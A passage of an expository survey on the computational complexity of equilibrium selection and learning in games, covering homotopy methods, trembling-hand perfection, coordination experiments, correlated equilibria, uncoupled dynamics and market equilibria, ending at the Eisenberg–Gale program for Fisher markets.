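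In almost every game, a single path of equilibria leads from the starting game to the original game. But *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding the equilibrium at the end of this path is PSPACE-complete. This holds even for two players and when the starting game is built from initial beliefs, as Harsanyi and Selten prescribe.

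Their proof uses a stricter version of the end-of-the-line problem, which accepts only the end of the path that starts at the all-zeros string. There seems to be no short proof that a claimed answer is correct, because the ends of other paths look the same.

This version is PSPACE-complete because a path can represent a computation. We can rewrite any program that uses limited memory so that each step can be undone. The possible contents of the memory become the nodes, each step becomes an arrow, and the path from the program's initial state ends at its answer.

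To turn a path into a tracing problem, Goldberg and his co-authors reuse the coloured cube from the proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. They start with a cube whose interior has colour 0 everywhere, so its function has a single fixed point, near the corner where the line from the all-zeros string begins. They gradually blend this function into the one for the cube that contains all the lines. Where both cubes have colour 0, every blend pushes points in the same direction, so no fixed point can appear there. The path of fixed points therefore cannot cross to a different line, so it must finish at the other end of the line that starts at the corner. In the corresponding game, an extra player acts as a switch between the two functions.

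Finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure reaches in a two-player game is harder than deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium with a given total payoff, unless all of PSPACE lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. The three-player problem is ∃ℝ-complete and so lies in that level.

This is a serious problem for a theory of how rational players choose, because the players themselves would have to do the calculation or go through the adjustments. Goldberg and colleagues also construct fixed-point problems in which the path reverses direction exponentially many times. In a game, a reversal would mean that the players go back to giving their initial beliefs more weight. But the result concerns worst cases, and the hunters' path can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

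### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Another approach is to rule out implausible equilibria and hope that only one is left. Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, rules out equilibria that depend on the other players never making mistakes.

Suppose several workers each choose an effort from 1 to 7, effort costs nothing, and each worker's pay rises with the lowest effort anyone chooses. If everyone chooses 1, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that all the others will choose more than 1 by mistake, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1. Only the equilibrium in which everyone chooses 7 is perfect.

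Formally, an equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of profiles approaches it in which every player uses every strategy with positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in each profile. All three of the hunters' equilibria are perfect. A hunter who strictly prefers Stag when the others always play it still prefers it if they occasionally play Hare by mistake, and the same reasoning applies to the equilibrium in which everyone plays Hare. The mixed equilibrium is perfect because every hunter already uses both strategies.

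With two players, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A strategy is weakly dominated if another is at least as good against everything the opponent can do and sometimes better. Linear programming can quickly check for this. Miltersen proved in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008) that, with three players, checking whether a given pure equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard. The result also appears in Miltersen's later work with Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen.

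A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff to which the opponents can hold that player. Suppose the second and third players each choose heads or tails, and the first player gets 4 for guessing both choices correctly and 0 otherwise. If the opponents toss fair coins, every guess has an expected payoff of 1. They cannot hold the first player below 1, because at least one of the four combinations always has a probability of at least 1/4. The first player's minmax value is therefore 1.

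Now we give each player an extra strategy, Out. The second and third players always get 0. The first player gets r if anyone plays Out and the guessing payoff otherwise. All Out is an equilibrium, because no player can change any payoff by switching alone. If r = 2, all Out is also perfect, because if the opponents' rare mistakes are fair coin tosses, the first player has no reason to guess. If r = 0, it is not perfect, because whatever mistakes the opponents make, some guess pays at least 1 on average when neither of them plays Out, and the same as Out when one of them does.

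The same construction works with any three-player game in place of the guessing game. All Out is perfect if r is above the first player's minmax value, and not if r is below it. Christian Borgs and his co-authors had already proved that deciding whether the minmax value of a three-player game is above or below r is NP-hard. The two opponents must randomize independently, so the problem contains products of their probabilities. According to Schaefer and colleagues, Hansen proved a stronger result in 2019, that checking whether an equilibrium of a three-player game is perfect is ∃ℝ-complete.

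Finding a perfect equilibrium is easier than checking one, because a search algorithm can choose which mistakes to consider, while a checking algorithm must determine whether any pattern of mistakes supports the given equilibrium. With three or more players, approximating some perfect equilibrium is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as approximating some Nash equilibrium, according to *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014).

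*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) has similar results for refinements of equilibrium in games with several moves. Other refinements can rule out every equilibrium of a game. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every player gives positive probability to all of their best replies. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) notes that every two-player game has such an equilibrium, but some games with three or more players have none.

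### Rare mistakes in the long run

In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and independently Peyton Young, modeled people who play a game over and over, usually choosing a best reply to what others did before but occasionally making a mistake. In the long run, the population spends almost all its time in whichever equilibrium takes the most mistakes to leave.

Suppose 100 people hunt in random groups of three, and Stag is the best reply when more than 57.7% of them played it in the previous round. It takes 43 mistakes in the same round to move everyone from Stag to Hare, and 58 to move everyone from Hare to Stag. With a mistake rate of 1%, the 15 extra mistakes make the move to Stag about 10³⁰ times rarer than the move to Hare, so the population almost always plays Hare. If they hunted in pairs instead, the cutoff would be one-third, and they would almost always play Stag.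 In games with two players and two strategies, the equilibrium that a population plays most often when mistakes are rare is the risk-dominant one.

The state to expect in the long run is often easy to compute from a payoff table. If a fixed group of players reply to the previous round, each cell of the table is a possible state, and moving from one cell to another takes some number of mistakes. Young showed that the long-run state is the one that can be reached from all the others, through a tree of moves, with the fewest mistakes in total. Standard algorithms find this tree in time polynomial in the number of cells. But a large population has many more states, since 100 people can be divided among ten strategies in about 4 trillion ways.

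The long run can also be too long to matter. In the example with groups of three, 43 mistakes in one round would occur about once every 10⁵⁷ rounds, so a population that starts at all Stag would in practice stay there.

### What people do

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported the best-known experiment on selection in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each got 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. After every round, the experimenters announced the lowest effort.

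As in Turocy's three-player effort game, it was an equilibrium for all the students to choose the same effort level, whichever level that was, so there were seven pure equilibria. Each student got $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only $0.10.

Payoff dominance predicts an effort of 7. Refinements like perfection don't rule out any of the pure equilibria, because in each one every player's choice is the only best reply. The students' choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven sessions from the fourth round on.

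Crawford attributes this to uncertainty about the other players. Raising one's effort from 1 to 2 costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else does the same, so it pays only if the probability of that is at least 1/2. With 14 others choosing independently, each must raise their effort with a probability of about 95%. To test whether the students had misunderstood the game, the experimenters made effort free for some rounds, as in the workers' example. By the fifth of these rounds, 96% chose 7. When the cost of effort returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

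The number of players made a large difference. When the same students played in fixed pairs, 90% of them reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When their partners changed every round, their effort showed no clear trend. Weber (2006) collected results from several such experiments in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*.

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round 5 | Lowest effort was 1 in round 5 |
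|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Weber then tried to build successful large groups out of pairs. Two people played for several rounds while the others watched and gradually joined, until all 12 were playing. Several of these groups kept the lowest effort above 1, and some kept it at 7. The lowest effort never got above 1 in groups that started with all 12 players, or in groups that grew from pairs but whose new members had not seen the earlier results.

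People can also coordinate well if they choose whom to play with. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* reports that this led to the best equilibrium whatever the size of the group, and raised total payoffs by 40% to 60%.

History had a strong effect in a related experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. With three minor exceptions, every group settled on the median of its first round, and that median differed between groups.

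In two-player games, risk dominance predicts choices better than payoff dominance does, but it is far from reliable. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. Stag was risk-dominant in two of the 18 versions, and most people chose it in both by the eighth round. In the other versions, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0% to 90%.

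Dal Bó and colleagues found that a graded measure explains behaviour better. Their measure is the highest probability of the other player choosing Hare at which Stag is still a best reply. For two hunters with a stag worth 3 and a hare worth 1, this limit is 2/3. In their own experiment, people played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds. In the last round, 9% chose Stag in the game with the lowest limit, 0.09, and 97% did in the game with the highest, 0.77. But in one game with a limit of 0.53, where Stag was risk-dominant, only 40% chose it. In two of the games, people also chose Stag more often when they played only that game, a difference that no rule based only on a game's own payoffs can explain.

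### Asking a mediator

A mediator can privately tell each player their part of a correlated equilibrium, so the players don't have to guess. The mediator can find the best such equilibrium quickly with linear programming.

Let x(s) be the probability that the mediator draws combination s, uᵢ(s) player i's payoff from it, and W(s) the total payoff. Let s with b in place of a be the combination in which player i switches from a to b and the others stay put. The best correlated equilibrium solves the following linear program:

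- maximize the sum of x(s)·W(s) over all combinations s;
- for every player i and every two strategies a and b, the sum of x(s)·[uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(s with b in place of a)], over all s in which player i plays a, must be at least 0;
- every x(s) must be at least 0, and all of them must add up to 1.

The condition in the second line means that a player who hears "play a" does not gain on average by playing b. In the hunters' game there are eight unknowns and six such conditions. Writing x(SHS), for example, for the probability that only the second hunter plays Hare, the condition for the first hunter to follow the advice to play Stag is

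3x(SSS) ≥ x(SSS) + x(SSH) + x(SHS) + x(SHH).

The solution is x(SSS) = 1. For three players with 100 strategies each, the program has a million unknowns and 29,700 conditions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* points out that linear programming can maximize the total payoff, or any other weighted sum of payoffs, in time polynomial in the size of the table.

A mediator can also raise the total payoff above that of any Nash equilibrium, because the players no longer have to randomize independently. Suppose two drivers at an intersection each get 6 if both yield, 7 for going while the other yields, 2 for yielding while the other goes, and 0 if both go. The Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 9.33, has each driver yield with probability 2/3. A mediator can raise the total to 10.5 by telling both drivers to yield half the time and, the other half, telling one driver chosen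 at random to go and the other to yield. A driver told to yield then expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, so yielding and going give the same expected payoff, 4.67, and the driver has no reason to disobey.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the program's answer is an upper limit on the total payoff of any Nash equilibrium. But a mediator does not entirely remove the problem of selection. If the mediator recommends that everyone play Stag, but a hunter expects the others to ignore the advice and play Hare, that hunter should play Hare too.

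### Games too large to write as a table

The program grows with the full payoff table, even when far fewer numbers can describe the game. Suppose 30 people sit in a circle, each with two strategies, and each person's payoff depends only on their own choice and their two neighbours' choices. Eight numbers per person, or 240 in all, describe the game, but the program has about a billion unknowns, one for each combination of the 30 players' strategies. It has only 60 conditions that make players follow the advice.

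Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to find some correlated equilibrium in such games. Their algorithm puts a weight on each of the 60 conditions. For any choice of weights, it is easy to find independent mixed strategies for the players that make the weighted sum of the conditions 0. The algorithm uses these strategies to adjust the weights and repeats this a polynomial number of times. A small linear program then finds a mixture of the collected strategy profiles that is a correlated equilibrium. The only requirement specific to the game is a fast way to compute a player's expected payoff when everyone randomizes independently, as *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) explains.

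This method does not find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. To do that, the algorithm would have to search the billion combinations for a single good one, which can be NP-hard. For example, suppose each player is a country on a map and chooses one of three colours, and gets 1 if all its neighbours choose a different colour from its own and 0 otherwise. A correlated equilibrium in which every country gets 1 exists exactly when three colours are enough for the map, and deciding this is NP-complete.

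Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that in compressed games it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is higher than the worst one's. They also found exceptions, such as games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and a summary of everyone's choices. For games with several moves, *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) shows that deciding whether a sufficiently good equilibrium exists is NP-complete for several versions of correlated equilibrium.

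When each player has too many strategies to list, finding even one correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a few linear inequalities describe each player's options, such as the ways to send traffic through a road network. It proves that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete if the algorithm must list the strategy profiles in its answer and the probability of each.

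Anagnostides and colleagues start their proof with a game of imitation. One player tries to choose the same point x as the other, who tries to choose f(x) for some function f. In a Nash equilibrium both must choose a fixed point of f. A correlated equilibrium can instead use a finite set of points, each of which is an average of the values of f at points in the set. To recover a fixed point, they make the players imitate several functions at once, each of which moves x a different small fraction of the way to f(x). The same averages have to work for all of these functions, which is possible only if one of the points is close to a fixed point of f.

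## Whether players reach equilibrium by repeated play

The algorithms in the earlier sections read the whole payoff table, and so does a mediator. Real players usually know their own payoffs but not everyone else's. Several theorems limit a common defence of the Nash equilibrium, which is that such players will still reach one by playing repeatedly and adjusting to each other.

### Adjusting without knowing the others' payoffs

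A dynamic is a rule for how the players' strategies change over time. It is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends only on that player's own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies. Shifting gradually towards a best reply is uncoupled, but moving straight towards the game's equilibrium is not, because a player needs everyone's payoffs to find it.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. They assume that the dynamic is smooth and that small displacements from equilibrium die out exponentially, but not that the players are rational or even try to raise their payoffs.

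One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Player i gets 0 for matching that opponent, 1 for differing by choosing tails, and aᵢ for differing by choosing heads, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all close to 1.

Three players in a circle, each choosing heads or tails, cannot all differ from the next one, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, all three randomize. Let x₁ be the first player's probability of heads. The third player gets a₃(1 − x₁) on average from heads and x₁ from tails. These must be equal for the third player to randomize, so x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃). If a₃ = 1, the first player chooses heads with probability 0.5, and if a₃ = 1.1, with probability about 0.524. The first player's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a number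 that only the third player knows.

Suppose some uncoupled dynamic always converges to equilibrium. If a₃ = 1.1 and the other two numbers are 1, the equilibrium has the first player at 0.524 and the others at 0.5, so the first player must stay at 0.524 while the others play 0.5. Changing a₃ to 1 moves the first player's equilibrium probability to 0.5 but leaves that player's own payoffs unchanged. Because the dynamic is uncoupled, the first player must still stay at 0.524 when the others play 0.5. The same argument applies to every probability near 0.5, so the first player has no tendency to return to 0.5 after a small drift while the others play 0.5.

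Similar reasoning shows that near the equilibrium each player reacts only to the next player's drift. If the three players have drifted by small amounts u₁, u₂ and u₃, these amounts change at rates c·u₂, d·u₃ and e·u₁, for some constants c, d and e. The drift dies out only if all three cube roots of the product cde have negative real parts, which is impossible because the three cube roots of any number add up to 0. If c, d and e are all −1, for example, the roots are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i, and the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

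Players who know their own payoffs and the others' strategies can tell when they are in equilibrium, but Hart and Mas-Colell point out that this information does not guarantee that they will reach one.

According to Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds eventually reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) note in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* that remembering only one round is not enough in general.

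Rules that also track extra quantities, such as how fast payoffs are changing, have a different limit. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any given mixed equilibrium, some rule of this kind makes it stable, but every such rule fails in some other game.

The random rules amount to exhaustive search. A player who is not playing a best reply picks a new strategy at random, and this goes on until all the players happen to be playing best replies. With 30 players and two strategies each, there are about a billion combinations to search, so it matters whether a cleverer rule could be much faster.

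### Counting the bits

Communication complexity measures how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each of them holds part of the input. It doesn't count any computation they do on their own.

Conitzer and Sandholm observed in 2004 that if finding an equilibrium requires exchanging many bits, every uncoupled dynamic needs many rounds to reach one. Suppose Alice knows the first player's payoffs and Bob the second's. Alice can run the first player's rule and tell Bob each choice, and Bob can do the same for the second player. If the rules reach an equilibrium in T rounds of a game with N strategies per player, Alice and Bob find one by exchanging about 2T·log₂ N bits.

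The standard hard problem in this field is disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold a list of items from a catalogue of k items and must decide whether the lists overlap. Consider the 2ᵏ cases, one for each list Alice might hold, in which Bob's list contains exactly the items missing from Alice's. Suppose two of these cases led to the same messages. If we swapped Bob's lists between them, the messages would stay the same, because each person sees only their own list and the messages so far. But the lists would now overlap in at least one of the two cases, so the answer there would be wrong. Each of the 2ᵏ cases therefore needs its own sequence of messages, which takes at least k bits.

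Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, turn disjointness into a game. For example, 30 players with two strategies each are divided into two teams of 15, and each team has a private list of combinations of all 30 players' choices. If the players' combination is on a team's list, everyone on that team gets 2. Otherwise, one of the team's first two members gets 1 if their choices match, the other gets 1 if they differ, and the rest of the team gets 0. One of those two then always gets 0 and would gain by switching, so a combination is a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists.

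Thirty players with two strategies each can play 2³⁰ combinations of strategies, so deciding whether their game has a pure equilibrium takes about a billion bits of communication. The players reveal 30 bits per round, so they need at least 36 million rounds. The number of bits grows as 2ⁿ for n players, and Hart and Mansour show that this is also true on average when coin tosses determine each player's best replies.

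For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour construct a family of games, each with a single equilibrium that no other game in the family shares. In equilibrium, the first player's probability depends on the average of 2ⁿ⁻² bonuses that only the second player knows. Each bonus is either 0 or a particular fraction, chosen so that every pattern of bonuses gives a different average. To play the right probability, the first player must learn the whole pattern, which takes 2ⁿ⁻² bits.

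This argument requires an exact equilibrium. With 30 players, the first player's probability would have to encode 268 million yes-or-no facts, and no real player needs such precision. Hart and Mansour note that their method does not apply to approximate equilibria, which always have short descriptions, and they leave that case open.

### Approximate equilibria

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that, for some small constant ε, players must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits to find an ε-equilibrium in games with n players and two strategies each, and at least N^ε bits in two-player games with N strategies each. The first bound holds even if a small fraction of the players may play any strategy.

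These bounds count only the information that the players must exchange, so they would apply even to players with unlimited computing power. They do not assume that P ≠ NP or that any particular problem is hard.

Finding an approximate equilibrium is hard, but checking one takes very little communication. If somebody announces one with a short description, each player can check it against their own payoffs and say yes or no.

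The proof starts from a version of the end-of-the-line problem in which the information about the graph is split between Alice and Bob. Each node has three bits that describe whether a path passes through it and where the path goes. For each bit, Alice has a long list of zeros and ones and Bob has the position of the bit in that list, so neither can read it alone. Babichenko and Rubinstein show that to find the end of a path, Alice and Bob must then exchange a number of bits that grows as a power of the number of nodes.

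They next turn the paths into a function f whose approximate fixed points reveal the ends of paths, much as in the proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Calculating f at a point requires information about only one or two nearby nodes.

The last step is an imitation game like the one in the previous section. Alice tries to match her point x to Bob's point y, and Bob tries to match y to f(x). But Bob does not know f, so his payoffs cannot depend on it directly. The game therefore also rewards Bob for correctly naming the node near x and his positions for it, and rewards Alice for correctly naming the entries at those positions. Bob's payoff then uses the entries Alice named, so each player's payoff table depends only on what that player knows. In any approximate equilibrium, both players almost always answer correctly, so y is close to the true f(x).

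Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised the two-player lower bound to almost N² bits. Sending a whole payoff table takes about N² bits, so in the worst games the players can do little better than that. The bound holds only for small enough ε. When ε is about 0.382, a number of bits polynomial in log N is enough.

Many games that economists study have structure that reduces how much players need to communicate. Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* gives the example of 100 commuters who each choose between two routes. If a commuter cares only about how many others take each route, 200 numbers describe that commuter's payoffs. Without this structure, when it also matters who takes each route, describing them would take 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

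### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

Dropping uncoupledness, so that rules can use everyone's payoffs, does not always solve the problem. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers deterministic, continuous rules that never move players who are already in equilibrium. It gives a game in which no such rule has a score that falls whenever the players are out of equilibrium and is the same at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

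Their game, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986, has two players with three strategies each. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA. A line of equilibria connects each cell to the next, and another connects CA back to AA, forming a loop. Along each line, one player keeps the same strategy while the other mixes two equally good ones. For instance, starting at AA, the column player can shift probability from A to C without losing anything, until the players reach AC. The game has no equilibria outside this loop.

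If such a rule existed, we could apply it to a film stretched across this loop inside the space of all strategy profiles, like soap film across a ring of wire. The rule would move the rest of the film but leave its edge in place. Because the rule is continuous, the film would never tear, and the falling score would eventually bring all of it into a thin tube around the loop. But a film that spans the loop has to cross the hole in the middle, which is outside the tube, so no such rule can exist. Adding a dummy player gives a three-player game with the same property.

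The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and his co-authors point out that a simple rule works in nondegenerate games. The players all move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to what they could gain by deviating, though this requires finding that equilibrium first.

They also extended the theorem to approximate equilibria for a family of games close to the one above, most of which are nondegenerate. An earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), reports that this holds for ε up to about 0.09. The extension requires every ε-equilibrium to be a resting point, which is a strong requirement because players in an ε-equilibrium may still gain by changing strategy.

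In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem for a wider range of learning rules, including some with changing step sizes or limited memory. The theorem does not cover random or discontinuous rules. Their new examples are games with curved payoffs, in which players look for strategies that no small change improves. In a normal-form game, a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so such strategies are Nash equilibria.

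### Whether players could compute the next step

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask what remains of the impossibility theorem if degenerate games are excluded and the strict definition of convergence is relaxed. They conclude that convergent rules exist but may be too hard for players to compute. They call a rule locally tractable if the players can compute each step in polynomial time, however many steps they need.

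A rule that always moves straight towards one equilibrium can be locally tractable for all games only if P = PPAD. With such a rule, we could find an equilibrium of any two-player game by computing the rule's direction at any point and drawing a line that way. An equilibrium would lie on the line, and it would be easy to find because the equilibrium conditions on a line are quadratic inequalities in one unknown.

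Biggar and colleagues also construct a rule that divides the space into regions and leads the players to a different equilibrium in each. The rule gives the players a direction to move from each point, and near the borders it adjusts these directions so that neighbouring regions agree. If the game has only one equilibrium, the direction at a random point leads straight to it. If there are several, the direction almost never points exactly at any of them. A fast way to compute this rule would let us decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, which is NP-hard. NP would then equal RP, the class of problems for which a fast randomized algorithm never wrongly answers yes and usually answers yes when that is correct.

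A third result covers any convergent rule with a score that improves at every step. If both the rule and the score were easy to compute, every problem in PPAD could be solved by improving a score until no further improvement is possible, which theorists do not expect.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a locally tractable rule that always converges would imply P = PPAD. The rule might take exponentially many steps, so it does not immediately give a fast algorithm. They also explain why the usual kind of proof is unlikely to work. Such a proof would query the rule at a few points and use the answers to compute an equilibrium. But an adversary could answer every query with a tiny step of a well-known, easily computed rule, and afterwards construct a convergent rule that fits all the answers. If P ≠ PPAD, those answers would not help compute an equilibrium.

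### What the average of play approaches

A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round, on average, by playing the best single strategy in every round. A learning rule is no-regret if the player's regret shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do. One such rule, multiplicative weights, gives every strategy a weight and increases the weights of strategies that would have done well. With m strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most √(ln m/(2T)) after T rounds. For 100 strategies, expected regret is at most 0.1 after about 230 rounds, however many players there are.

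If every player uses a no-regret rule, the distribution of strategy combinations they have played approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination from a known distribution and tells each player their part, and no player gains by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw. Here the mediator would pick a past round at random and tell each player to repeat what they did in it. A player who committed to a fixed strategy instead would gain at most their average regret per round, which tends to zero.

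A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a correlated equilibrium, which also requires that no player can gain by switching after hearing their advice. Suppose two friends choose between two cafés and each gets 1 if they meet. Either can walk for free or take a taxi that costs 0.1. The mediator tosses a coin and sends both by taxi to the same café, so each gets 0.9. A friend who commits in advance to walking to one café meets the other only half the time and gets 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a friend who has heard which café to go to could walk there and get 1.

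Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, not entirely seriously, a law that either the equilibrium concept or the dynamic must involve some coordination.

The amount of communication needed differs in the same way. In two-player games with N strategies each, Göös and Rubinstein report that about N·log N bits are enough for an approximate correlated equilibrium and a power of log N for a coarse one, compared with almost N² for a Nash equilibrium. With many players, Hart and Mansour show that a polynomial number of bits is enough for an exact correlated equilibrium. In their procedure, all the players run the same algorithm and announce only their own expected payoffs at each step.

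In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learning also brings the players' average strategies toward Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret is at most ε and the row player's average payoff is v. Then no row earns more than v + ε against the column player's average strategy, and no column holds the row player's average strategy below v − ε. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. This fails in three-player zero-sum games, because any two-player game becomes one when we add a dummy player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

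Even where the averages converge, play in each round may not. Milionis and colleagues list results showing that it can cycle, drift away from equilibrium or become chaotic under such rules, even in two-player zero-sum games.

### Potential games

A potential game has a single function, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. If players switch one at a time, and only when they gain, the potential rises at every step. There are finitely many combinations of strategies, so the players must eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium.

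The three hunters' game is a potential game. Its potential is 0, −1, −2 and 0 when zero, one, two and three hunters play Stag. The first two hunters to switch from Hare each lose 1, and the third gains 2. If two hunters are playing Stag, the outcome depends on who moves next. If the third hunter moves next, that hunter switches to Stag and everyone ends up playing Stag. If one of the other two moves next, that hunter switches to Hare and everyone ends up playing Hare.

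Whether players reach equilibrium can depend on whether they take turns. If all 100 commuters start on the same route and respond at once, they all switch to the other route, and then back again.

Reaching an equilibrium can still take a very long time. Hart and Mansour consider games in which every sequence of improving moves eventually stops, a class that includes all potential games. They prove that with n players and four strategies each, finding a pure equilibrium can require the players to exchange a number of bits that grows as 2^(n/2).

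Players who learn by repeated play may at least avoid some bad equilibria. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) examines congestion games, such as the commuters' game, that theorists designed to have equilibria as inefficient as possible. It finds that those equilibria are unstable, so players who start near one move away from it. The All Hare equilibrium is stable, because hunters return to it after a small drift towards Stag.

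## Computing the equilibrium of a market

When economists say that a market reaches an equilibrium, they usually mean a competitive equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. In a competitive equilibrium, each trader takes prices as fixed and responds only to them.

### Prices that clear a market

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published the standard model of a market in 1954. Its simplest version is the exchange economy, in which each trader brings some amount of each good. Each trader has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to bundles of goods the trader likes better. The full model adds firms, owned by the traders, that turn some goods into others.

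A competitive equilibrium of an exchange economy is a price for each good and a bundle for each trader such that:

- each trader's bundle costs no more than the goods they brought;
- no other bundle the trader can afford has a higher utility;
- traders buy no more of any good than there is, and all of any good whose price is above zero.

Arrow and Debreu proved that a market equilibrium exists under mild conditions. Their proof adds a fictitious player who chooses the prices, and then uses a fixed-point theorem, so it gives no method for finding one.

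In a Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, buyers bring money instead of goods. The money has no use outside the market, and each buyer's budget does not depend on the prices.

Suppose Ann brings 12 apples to an exchange economy and Bob brings 12 loaves of bread. Ann's utility from a apples and b loaves is a^(1/3)·b^(2/3), so at any prices she spends a third of her income on apples and the rest on bread. Bob's is √(ab), so he spends half on each. Doubling every price also doubles every income, so only relative prices matter, and we can let a loaf cost 1 and an apple cost p.

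Ann's income is 12p, so she buys 4 apples and 8p loaves. Bob's income is 12, so he buys 6/p apples and 6 loaves. The apples sell out when 4 + 6/p = 12, which gives p = 3/4. Ann ends up with 4 apples and 6 loaves, and Bob with 8 apples and 6 loaves. The bread sells out too. Traders spend their whole incomes, so the goods they want always have the same total value as the goods they brought. If every market but one balances, the last must balance too. Economists call this Walras's law.

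Traders like Ann and Bob, who spend a fixed share of their income on each good, have Cobb–Douglas utilities. Their spending is linear in the prices, so a computer can find the equilibrium for any number of traders and goods by solving linear equations.

### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if each trader would always like more of something. This means that no other division of the same goods makes one trader better off without making another worse off.

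Suppose another division were better for Ann and no worse for Bob. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it. Bob's must cost at least his income, because otherwise he could have bought it and spent the leftover money on more goods. The new bundles would then cost more than the two incomes combined. But they contain only the goods that Ann and Bob brought, which are worth exactly those incomes, so no such division exists.

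Economists call a Pareto-optimal outcome efficient. This is a much weaker property than being best, since giving Ann all the apples and all the bread is also efficient. The theorem does imply that no competitive equilibrium is worse for everyone than another competitive equilibrium of the same economy. A Nash equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another, since all three hunters prefer the equilibrium in which they all choose Stag to the one in which they all choose Hare.

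### Fixed budgets

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed how to find the equilibrium of a Fisher market by solving a single optimization problem. If buyer i has budget bᵢ and utility uᵢ, the problem is to divide the goods among the buyers to maximize the sum of bᵢ·log uᵢ.

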